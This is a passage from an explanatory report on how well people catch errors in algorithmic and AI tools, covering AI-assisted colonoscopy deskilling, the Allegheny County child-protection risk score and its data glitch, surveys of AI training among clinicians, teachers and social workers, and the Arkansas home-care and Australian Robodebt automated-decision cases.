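| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

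But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. And a few hundred procedures with AI can't show what happens to someone who trains with it from the start and never learns to work without it.

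### What lost skill would do to overrides

If deskilling occurs, it would harm patients even while the AI is running. A doctor who can no longer spot a subtle polyp unaided will miss those the software leaves unmarked. She would correct fewer of the AI's errors (a lower *r*) and might also wrongly override more of its correct outputs (a higher *s*), because she would be less able to tell when it is right.

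The teacher who corrected 40% of wrong grades and spoiled 2% of right ones raised the number of correct grades from 900 to 922 in every 1,000. If years of confirming grades left her able to correct only 15% of wrong ones, and she still spoiled 2% of right ones, the number would be 897, which is lower than without her check. A more accurate system would also give her fewer errors to practise on.

Hospitals could easily overlook such a decline. While the AI is on, it finds most of what the doctor would have missed, and her growing agreement with it may look like justified trust. Comparing results with and without AI can also mislead. In Poland, the detection rate after the tool was introduced was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seemed to add about three percentage points. But unaided doctors had a higher detection rate than either of these before the tool was introduced. Budzyń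 and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI on other patients.

A hospital that wants to detect deskilling has to measure its doctors' unaided performance before it installs the system. Afterwards it has to keep doing some procedures without AI, record how long each examination takes, and check whether the mix of patients has changed.

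## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

A child-protection agency can't plant errors in its own risk scores, because a missed case could lead to a child's death. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault introduced errors by accident. Until the county fixed it in February 2019, some of the staff who decide whether to investigate a family saw wrong scores. Researchers could later calculate what the scores should have been.

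### The score and the default

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people. Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call its hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but most reports allege neglect, and staff can decide whether to investigate those. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

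Since August 2016, both have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The software uses county data such as earlier child-protection reports, court and jail records, and birth records. It estimates the probability that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also estimated the probability of another report if the county did not investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20, and each step covers a twentieth of the cases used to build the model. The score is therefore a rank rather than a probability, and a 20 puts a child in the top 5% for estimated risk. If a family has several children, staff see only the highest score.

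A 2023 draft of *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, describes what happens next. The exact cut-offs have changed over the years.

| Referral | What the screener sees | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | A notice recommending investigation, without the number | Only a supervisor |
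| Low score and no younger children | A notice recommending no investigation, without the number | Staff, with no special approval |
| All others | The number, with no recommendation | Does not apply |

The investigators who later visit the family don't see the score.

In late October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use and its score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. Harm differs from removal, since some children come to harm without the authorities finding out, and removal also depends on what investigators and judges decide. A screener who relied on the web page could therefore misread the score.

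### Wrong scores on real calls

The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the records used to calculate the score, so a mother with four earlier reports might have been counted as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated this as a natural experiment, an accident that varies one thing much as an experimenter might. They recalculated each score from corrected data and compared it with the score shown on screen. Most pairs matched or were close, but some differed enough to change the recommendation.

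| Score or notice on the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Default to investigate | All cases | 66% |
| Default to investigate | Too low for the default | 57% |

Among families with the same shown score, staff were about twice as likely to investigate those whose score was too low. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Their suspicions seem to have been well founded. When investigators visited the families with shown scores of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

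Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the defaults that the fault had wrongly triggered, but they also rejected 34% of all defaults, so they did only slightly better than if they had rejected defaults at random.

Families whose correct score should have triggered the default were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff recognised these families from other information. Ignoring the score altogether would have produced the same result, but staff don't seem to have done that in general, because their decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced. The county investigated 58% of families in this high-risk group before the launch and 71% afterwards. The tool may not explain all of that rise, since families whose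 high score was never shown to staff were investigated just as often as those for whom staff saw the notice.

A "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced with the right data, which could still have been a poor prediction. The study therefore shows that staff can compensate for missing data, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can tell when the model has made a poor prediction about a family.

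Screeners could compensate for the fault because it left the original records intact. They could open the county's database and see the earlier reports that the score had missed, and they had also heard the caller's account. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped too, since many screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed.

### Did experience help?

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested that suggestion on 14,475 referrals by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked without the tool, with 16 who joined after its launch and 49 temporary staff.

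Among referrals with similar allegations and the same displayed score, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of investigation by about 1.1 percentage points, so staff treated a family whose score was too low roughly as if it had scored 11 points higher. When the score was too high, they were about four percentage points less likely to investigate, which is equivalent to a score three points lower.

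For referrals without the default, the increase for scores that were too low was between 14 and 15 points in all three groups. So experience working without the tool doesn't seem to explain why staff caught the errors, although newcomers may have learned from senior colleagues in the same office. Newer screeners generally followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of investigation by 1.1 percentage points for them and 0.8 for senior screeners.

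Cheng and Chouldechova offer two possible reasons why staff corrected low scores more than high ones. Scores that are too low may be easier to spot, or staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. The first reason is plausible given how the fault worked, because staff could find a record that was left out of the score by looking in the database, but might find nothing there to show that a score was too high.

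### What screeners understood, and what the county withheld

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent some 37 hours watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The staff often rejected scores because they had information the model lacked. In one case, the father's record seemed to have pushed the score up, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. Staff also discounted repeated reports by parents fighting over custody, because each report can raise the score without the child being in any more danger.

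Staff knew much less about the tool itself. Before the launch, the county gave them a three-hour session on how the model worked and how well it predicted, but few of those interviewed remembered learning which facts it used or how much each one counted. The county publishes this information online but deliberately told its screeners little, fearing they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

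The screeners experimented with the tool by betting on the score before running it, or by leaving out a relative, running it again and comparing the results. One told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new allegations to a case and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. Experiences like these made some staff distrust the tool, and several said they would use it better if they knew how it calculated its scores.

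Their guesses were often partly right. Many believed, for instance, that a report with more people on it would get a higher score. The model adds risk for more parents and alleged perpetrators and subtracts some for more children. But the tool displays only the highest score among the children, so each additional child is another chance at a high score. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). The real effect is smaller because siblings share many of the same records.

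Staff also disagreed with the tool's purpose. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the score estimated the chance of removal within two years. No one had clearly explained how to combine the score with their judgment of current safety. Many disregarded mid-range scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found the same in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Those caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but rarely changed a decision to match them.

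Staff were also under pressure to agree with the tool. They knew that an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody had told them how many were too many, but some believed they had exceeded the limit in certain months. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overriding the default also required a written explanation, which staff found tedious. When they used the explanation to report a problem, they often heard nothing back or were told why the score was right. Some admitted following high scores against their own judgement. One screener who claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the tool did so in front of the researchers, even though the score was too low to trigger the default.

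Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, though thirteen interviews can't show how many overrides this pressure prevented. The glitch study covers only the first 17 months after the launch, when staff rejected a third of the defaults, so it may overstate how readily they override the tool today.

### Three answers about race

More than half of the county's neglect referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. Researchers seem to disagree about whether the tool reduces or worsens such disparities, largely because they compared different things.

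A separate team, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), estimated in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that if the tool had decided alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The county has never let the tool decide alone. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reported a similar disparity, with the tool alone flagging two thirds of Black children and about half of the others. In the decisions that staff made with the tool, the gap was nine points, so their overrides removed more than half of the disparity the tool would have produced. The tool alone predicted removal and further reports more accurately than the staff's decisions did, but staff were not trying to predict those outcomes.

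Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made before it existed. Their 2023 draft measured how often children were removed from home within three months of a referral that the county investigated. Before the tool, removal was 4.3 percentage points more common in referrals involving Black children. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.1 points, to about 1.2. The published version, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), reports a reduction of about 1.7 points, or 48% of the gap. It appears to count removals among all neglect referrals, including those the county did not investigate. The draft also found a smaller effect when it counted removals this way.

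The share of investigations that end in removal can fall even when the county removes just as many children. Suppose the county investigates 100 Black families and removes children from nine of them. If the default then adds 25 low-risk families and none loses a child, the removal rate falls from 9% to 7.2%, although the county has separated the same nine families and investigated 25 more. The draft acknowledges that this kind of effect could explain part of its result. It also suggests a more favorable explanation, that earlier investigation let the county help families before removal became necessary. Removals per referral are a better measure because extra investigations don't increase the denominator.

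The published paper also found that the gap in investigation rates fell by 3.3 points, from 11 points before the tool was introduced. The drop was concentrated among high-scoring referrals, to which the default usually applies. In the draft, it seems to have come largely from more investigations of high-scoring white families. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, as the draft discloses.

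The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked whether the tool's design was fair. Its audit partner, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), says that both the ACLU and the US Justice Department were concerned about the tool "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Some facts that raise a score never expire, so a family may remain under suspicion no matter how much its circumstances change. A screener can disregard an old record, as one did for a parent with a clean history over the past decade, but has to do so again on every call.

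| Source | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The tool alone with staff using the tool | Gap in investigations of 20 points with the tool alone, 9 with staff |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2023 draft | Investigated referrals before and after the tool | Gap in removals reduced from 4.3 points to about 1.2 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2026 | Neglect referrals before and after the tool | Gap in removals reduced by 1.7 points, in investigations by 3.3 |
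| HRDAG, with the ACLU | The facts used in the score with what the auditors considered fair | Some facts count against a family permanently |

These findings can all be true. Staff and the tool can each reduce the other's disparities if their joint decisions show less disparity than either's would alone. Cheng and colleagues found that the racial gap was somewhat smaller when staff used the tool than it had been with staff alone. A smaller racial gap wouldn't resolve the ACLU's objection, though, because the tool could still treat disabled parents unfairly.

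The fault complicates comparisons of Black and white families with the same displayed score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at a given displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether the score was too high or too low, because the fault had inflated white families' scores more often than Black families' scores.

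The dispute about disability has reached the courts. In April, NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The lawsuit names only people as defendants, but NCCPR expects the screening tool to come under scrutiny too. Families can't easily raise such objections because the county doesn't let them see their scores.

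### Why these staff caught errors that others missed

The Allegheny screeners could check the AI's output against the caller's account and the family's records, while the caseworkers who used a chatbot had only their memory. Access to the evidence isn't always enough, since radiologists missed cancers that the software hadn't marked even with the whole mammogram in front of them. But a list of earlier reports is much easier to notice than a faint tumour.

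The screeners also had time, since a typical call and its report took 25 to 35 minutes. According to Cheng and colleagues, screeners made their recommendation before running the tool, so they had their own opinion to compare with the score. The tool gave them only a number, which is less persuasive than a chatbot's fluent argument. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

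The staff's success is easy to exaggerate, however, because the glitch study could only compare rates of investigation. Nobody knew the right decision for each family. Even among families for whom staff saw a score of 11 to 15 that was too low, they did not investigate about 40%. Some of those decisions may have been right, but others may have been uncaught errors.

Staff elsewhere could probably catch similar errors if they can see the original records and have time to read them. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the places that use such tools. In a Colorado field experiment, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see a risk score. They report in *Better Together?* that access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 29%. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the results suggest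 that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegations. This is encouraging evidence that a score can complement workers' own information, but it doesn't show whether they noticed when a score was wrong.

Errors in the records themselves would be much harder to catch. If a clerk attached a cousin's criminal conviction to a father's file, the model would use it to calculate the score. A screener who checked the database would find the same conviction, which would seem to confirm the high score.

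The screeners also compensated for the fault without knowing it existed. Each could see that a particular score looked wrong, but odd scores didn't seem unusual to people who didn't know how the tool worked. To find a fault like this, the county has to recalculate a sample of scores from the original records and compare them with the scores staff saw.

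## Surveys of who knows AI is involved and who has been trained

The screeners in Allegheny County knew that the score came from software, and the county had given them a three-hour session on it. Many clinicians, teachers and social workers have had less preparation than that, and many patients don't know whether AI was used in their care. The evidence on both points comes mainly from surveys, which can measure how many people use AI and have had training in it, but not how many errors those people catch.

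### Clinicians

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, run by a health nonprofit and the polling company Gallup, released two American surveys in November 2026. Of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI at work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training in it, according to HealthDay (2026). So at least 69% had used AI without formal training, which is more than three quarters of all users.

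In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 73% of physicians reported some AI training, which seems to contradict this. But the AMA counted training from any of eight sources, including employers and AI companies. Only 11% of the physicians with training, or about 8% of all respondents, said they had had "a lot" from any source. Both surveys could be right if most physicians have had a short module or a vendor's demonstration and few have taken a course.

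Doctors mostly use AI for text. In the AMA survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care and 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, while 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The experiments with marked scans and planted misdiagnoses therefore cover only a small part of what doctors now have to check. Errors in a summary may be harder to find, since a doctor has to read the original to notice what the software left out.

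In an Ipsos poll of 355 doctors and nurses in March 2026, reported by TechTarget, 48% used generative AI every day but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it. Some of the others may work in hospitals with a policy they have never seen, which would not help them.

More clinicians use AI than trust it. *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* (Rai) reports on a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries. About half used AI at work, but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, and only 19% did so in the United States. Among those who used AI for work, 56% frequently or always used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. A hospital can measure the error rate of its own bleed detector, but it can't tell staff much about how often a chatbot it didn't choose will give them wrong answers.

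### Teachers

AI training for American teachers has spread quickly from a low base. Heubeck (2026) reports in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* that almost 60% of teachers had received no training in October 2024, compared with 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% last winter. In the latest survey, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training. That leaves about 27% who had some training but less than this, perhaps a single session.

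The content of training may matter more than the number of sessions. A school principal in Connecticut told Heubeck that his team began with planning lessons, scheduling and writing emails to parents, and had found it harder to move beyond these tasks. Heubeck also quotes a manager at a training organisation who says this is common. Learning to draft emails with a chatbot does not better prepare a teacher to notice that a suggested grade is wrong.

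Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed more than 2,000 public school teachers in February and March 2026. Six in ten used AI for work, K-12 Dive reports, but 82% had received no formal guidance on applying it to their tasks. Nearly 60% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using it to grade or give feedback. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty school districts trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to RAND research cited by K-12 Dive.

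An opinion article in the American Courant reports that nearly 80% of district technology leaders say they have AI guidelines, while most teachers say they can't find any. Both groups may be answering truthfully, but it is teachers who must decide whether to confirm a grade.

### Social workers

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of social workers. It covered 1,179 in the United States between October 2025 and February 2026, and 63.5% had used AI in their current role. When choosing challenges from a list, 26.6% selected lack of training or understanding. This figure doesn't measure how many had no training, because untrained people who didn't see that as a problem wouldn't have selected it. About 53% said training would help them, and 67% wanted clear guidelines on ethical use.

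Research in Practice surveyed 155 social workers in England in spring 2025 for the profession's regulator, Social Work England. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 40% had used AI with direction from their employer and 24% had used generative AI without such direction. Of those who had graduated in the past five years, 86% had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

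Written policies seem to be rare, although the evidence comes from small samples. The vast majority of 103 American social workers said their employer provided little guidance and had few policies, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026). *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers experienced British social workers who supervise students on placement. None knew of an AI policy at their employer, and the few trying out AI tools often did so covertly. A supervisor can't properly check an AI draft if the person submitting it hides where it came from.

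These surveys provide little information about the caseworkers who handle benefit claims or screen reports of child abuse. More than half of the social workers whom Borah and colleagues surveyed were clinical social workers or psychotherapists, and only 4.2% used predictive analytics to assess risk. The figures come mostly from people who write notes with a chatbot, and staff who see a risk score may be better or worse prepared.

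### Staff who don't know they are using AI

In the AMA survey, 9% of physicians were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, half the 2024 share. Of the social workers who answered, 143 (about 13%) did not know how far their organisation had adopted AI.

Both figures include only people who realise that they don't know. A teacher who thinks her reading software follows fixed rules will answer that she doesn't use AI, so the survey won't record her as uncertain. Sy Doan, a policy researcher at RAND, told Education Week (2024) that for this reason teachers' use of AI might be higher than surveys showed. Risk scores are especially easy to overlook because they are older than chatbots and many offices don't call them AI.

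People can also lose track of AI's involvement as documents pass between them. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* describes interviews at 17 councils in England and Scotland that use AI to transcribe social workers' conversations. A manager who later reads a case note may not know that software drafted it unless someone has labelled it. None of these surveys measured how often reviewers mistake an AI draft for a colleague's work. An employer could find out by giving staff a sample of real records and asking which ones AI had helped write.

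### What patients know and accept

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether AI had been used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Only 22% of those who said yes, or between 3% and 4% of all adults, felt they understood very or extremely well how their provider had used it.

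Many of the 37% are probably wrong, given that 89% of clinicians had used AI at work within a year. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because doctors and patients may not count a doctor looking up a drug with a chatbot as using AI in a patient's care.

It is less clear how often clinicians tell patients they use AI. *Medical AI needs bedside manners* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that 55% of professionals who use AI inform their patients. Even if that figure is right, it could include clinicians who tell only some of their patients, so the share of patients who are told may be lower.

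The table combines Pew's results on disclosure with those in Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), which come from the same survey:

| Task | Open to AI alone | Open to AI if a human does a final review | Not open to AI | Want to be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% | 80% |
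| Taking notes at an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% | 56% |

Most people who accept AI in diagnosis do so only if a human checks it. West Health and Gallup found similar views among 5,330 adults, of whom 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, and 9% would want AI to decide without a doctor's review. Their comfort depended little on how the doctor and the AI divided the work. For medical images, 53% were comfortable with AI doing the review if a doctor could overrule it, and 52% with a doctor doing the review with some help from AI. The order in which they work may matter more than patients realise, because doctors tend to defer more to an AI's answer when they see it before forming their own.

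HealthDay also reports a 20-point gap between the 56% of patients who were comfortable with this arrangement and the 36% of doctors who thought most of their patients would be. The gap doesn't measure how far doctors misjudge their patients, because it subtracts a share of doctors from a share of patients. Patients are so evenly divided that many doctors could have patients who are mostly uncomfortable.

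### Parents, claimants and public registers

Figures for parents and benefit claimants are harder to find. The English social workers thought it fairly simple to get consent to record a meeting for transcription, but much harder when the person was vulnerable or lacked the capacity to decide.

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and British public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. An entry typically describes a tool's purpose, the data behind it and staff's role in the decision. The British template also has fields for required staff training and how to appeal. A claimant who finds the entry can learn that an office uses a risk score, but not whether the office scored her, what her score was or whether the data were right. Families in Allegheny County face much the same limits.

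### What disclosure does to trust

In a survey reported by Medical Economics (2023), 65% of patients said they would be more comfortable if clinicians explained how they used AI. Experiments, however, suggest that disclosure reduces trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed that an AI, or a doctor using AI, had written it.

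Schilke and Reimann (2025) found a similar penalty outside medicine in *The transparency dilemma*. Across 13 experiments, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, so a clinic that doesn't disclose its use of AI risks losing more trust if patients find out another way.

The surveys and experiments may differ because a patient who imagines her doctor explaining how he used AI probably pictures him saying that he checked the result, while people in the experiments read only a line about the source. They may also differ because people make different assumptions when nothing is disclosed. Many patients already suspect that AI is involved, so an explanation could reassure them, whereas people who see no label may assume that a human did all the work.

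Lower trust is not in itself a reason to avoid telling patients that AI was involved. If patients trust advice more only because they don't know where it came from, the extra trust has no good basis. But a label that says only that AI was used works like a general warning and makes people doubt right and wrong advice alike. Specific information would be more useful. A patient who is told that software marked her scan and a radiologist read it independently could ask whether the two agreed.

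Healio's *Physician enthusiasm for AI on the rise; patients remain skeptical* (2025) reports that almost 66% of American adults did not trust their health system to use AI responsibly. Those with more general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of believing it would do so. A notice about AI is therefore unlikely to win over patients who already distrust their hospital.

When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, they put clear rules on liability first and requirements to tell patients about AI use last. The ranking doesn't show whether physicians think patients ought to know, since the question was about trust and adoption. Meanwhile, KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) lists disclosure among the most common subjects of American states'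 AI laws this year.

### What competency frameworks ask for

Professional bodies say staff should know far more about AI than most have had a chance to learn. UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* (2024) lists 15 competencies in five areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, its foundations and applications, its use in teaching, and its use in professional development. Each area has three levels. Teachers learn about human agency at the first level, but about human accountability for decisions made with AI only at the second. A teacher can hardly cover all this in one session, and only 31% of American teachers have had several sessions or ongoing training.

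Russell, Novak and colleagues (2023) described six areas of competence for clinicians in *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*. These include judging a tool's accuracy, safety and biases, and working out how it changes workflow. The 8% of physicians who reported a lot of training may have covered these areas, but the AMA asked how much training physicians had received from each source, so its results don't show whether any of it taught them where a tool fails.

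Even staff who met either framework in full would still need local accuracy figures and enough time, which only their employer can provide.

### Confidence and detection

A clinician who reports training and feels confident may still miss a wrong output. The Pakistani doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output would all have reported formal training. The caseworkers with simulated chatbots had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, so a survey of their trust in it would have been a very poor measure of its quality or their use of it.

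People may also judge their own risk more leniently than other people's. In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were concerned that AI would erode the skills of students and residents, but only 28% were as concerned about their own. Established physicians have some reason to be less concerned about themselves, because they learned to work without AI. But physicians who were gradually losing skills might not notice, and would then also report less concern about themselves.

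The surveys also have the usual weaknesses. Borah and colleagues warn that people with strong views may have been more likely to take part, and that respondents may have misremembered or given the answers they thought they should. Gallup's margin of error for clinicians, 3.3 percentage points, covers only sampling error. The choice of question can affect results much more, as the difference between 20% and 73% with training shows.

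A hospital could learn more by adding a short test to its staff survey. It could show each clinician 12 outputs from a system they use, three of them wrong, and count how many errors they fix and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Three errors are too few to judge one person, but testing 200 clinicians would give the hospital 600 chances to see whether its staff catch an error.

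## Automated decisions that people struggled to challenge

When an agency cuts someone's benefit because of a computer's calculation, a lawsuit or public inquiry can force it to disclose facts that a survey would not find, such as who understood the calculation and who could have changed the result. Lawyers, investigators and journalists have documented four cases of automated decisions: home care in Arkansas, welfare debts in Australia, cheating allegations in Australia, and childcare benefits in the Netherlands. The systems ranged from a self-learning risk model to a rule that did little more than divide a person's income by a number of fortnights.

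### Home-care hours in Arkansas

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays carers to help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as bathing and dressing, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each applicant, asked a set of questions and decided how many hours of care to award. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants, describes this change.

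In May 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services found that 47% of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours of care. Some of them may have had more care than they needed, so this figure doesn't show how many of the cuts were wrong. But the department admitted that it had lost the data it used to set each group's hours, so it could hardly show that the cuts were right. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* reports that a group of severely disabled claimants said they had lost an average of 43% of their care, but this isn't the average for the whole programme.

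The head of the division that ran ARChoices and senior members of his staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically" until it had been using the algorithm for over a year and a half. He eventually worked out how the algorithm worked himself. Understanding the written rules might not have been enough either, because in a federal trial the department's software and the founder of the classification system produced different results for the same client.

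The nurses could see a person's needs but could no longer decide the hours of care. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the federal Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that, during the litigation, a federal official told the state it could not go back to nurses' discretion. There is a case for removing their discretion, since two nurses might award the same person different hours, but it left nobody able to make an exception for someone the formula fitted badly.

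Claimants, including 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs, learned of cuts to their hours from a notice and an 18-page assessment report. In November 2016, a federal judge ruled that the department had not given adequate notice of the change in how it set hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). A claimant who wanted to keep her old hours until the hearing had to appeal within ten days of receiving the notice, and if she lost, she would owe the department for the services received in the meantime.

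The claimants then sued in state court. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts and ruled that the claimants didn't have to go through the department's own appeals first. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that in May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule governing it. The claimants won because of how the state had introduced the algorithm, without a ruling on how well it measured their needs.

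After the victory, the state moved to another assessment tool, and KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* describes a lawsuit over that tool. According to the report, the department ended a woman's care in March 2019 on the day it received her appeal.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, which began with pilots in 2015 and continued until late 2019. It used no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The system took a person's income as reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight:

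assumed fortnightly income = income reported for the period ÷ number of fortnights in the period

If the assumed income was higher and the person couldn't explain the difference, the department demanded money back. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The system divides her $13,000 by 26 and counts $500 as her income in every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar above $150 (invented figures), it would calculate an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in total, even though she owed nothing. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the public inquiry explains that students were particularly exposed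 because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

That inquiry, a Royal Commission, published its findings in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Unlike their counterparts in Arkansas, senior officials understood the calculation and had reason to doubt it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. Frontline staff saw the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about averaged income with her supervisor in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

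Some officials also hid the problem from people who might have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in 2015 Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were helping to prepare the proposal, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others of corruption.

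Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details before deciding whether a debt existed. From September 2016, the new system sent out 20,000 notifications a week, and its designers intended it to process most cases without an officer. Usually, no reviewer could override the result before the department raised a debt.

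Many people didn't know they had to respond. The department wrote to old addresses and online accounts, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Royal Commission found that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Even people who truthfully confirmed their annual income could end up with a debt, because the system then averaged that income without warning them.

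To disprove a debt, people needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded the records itself.

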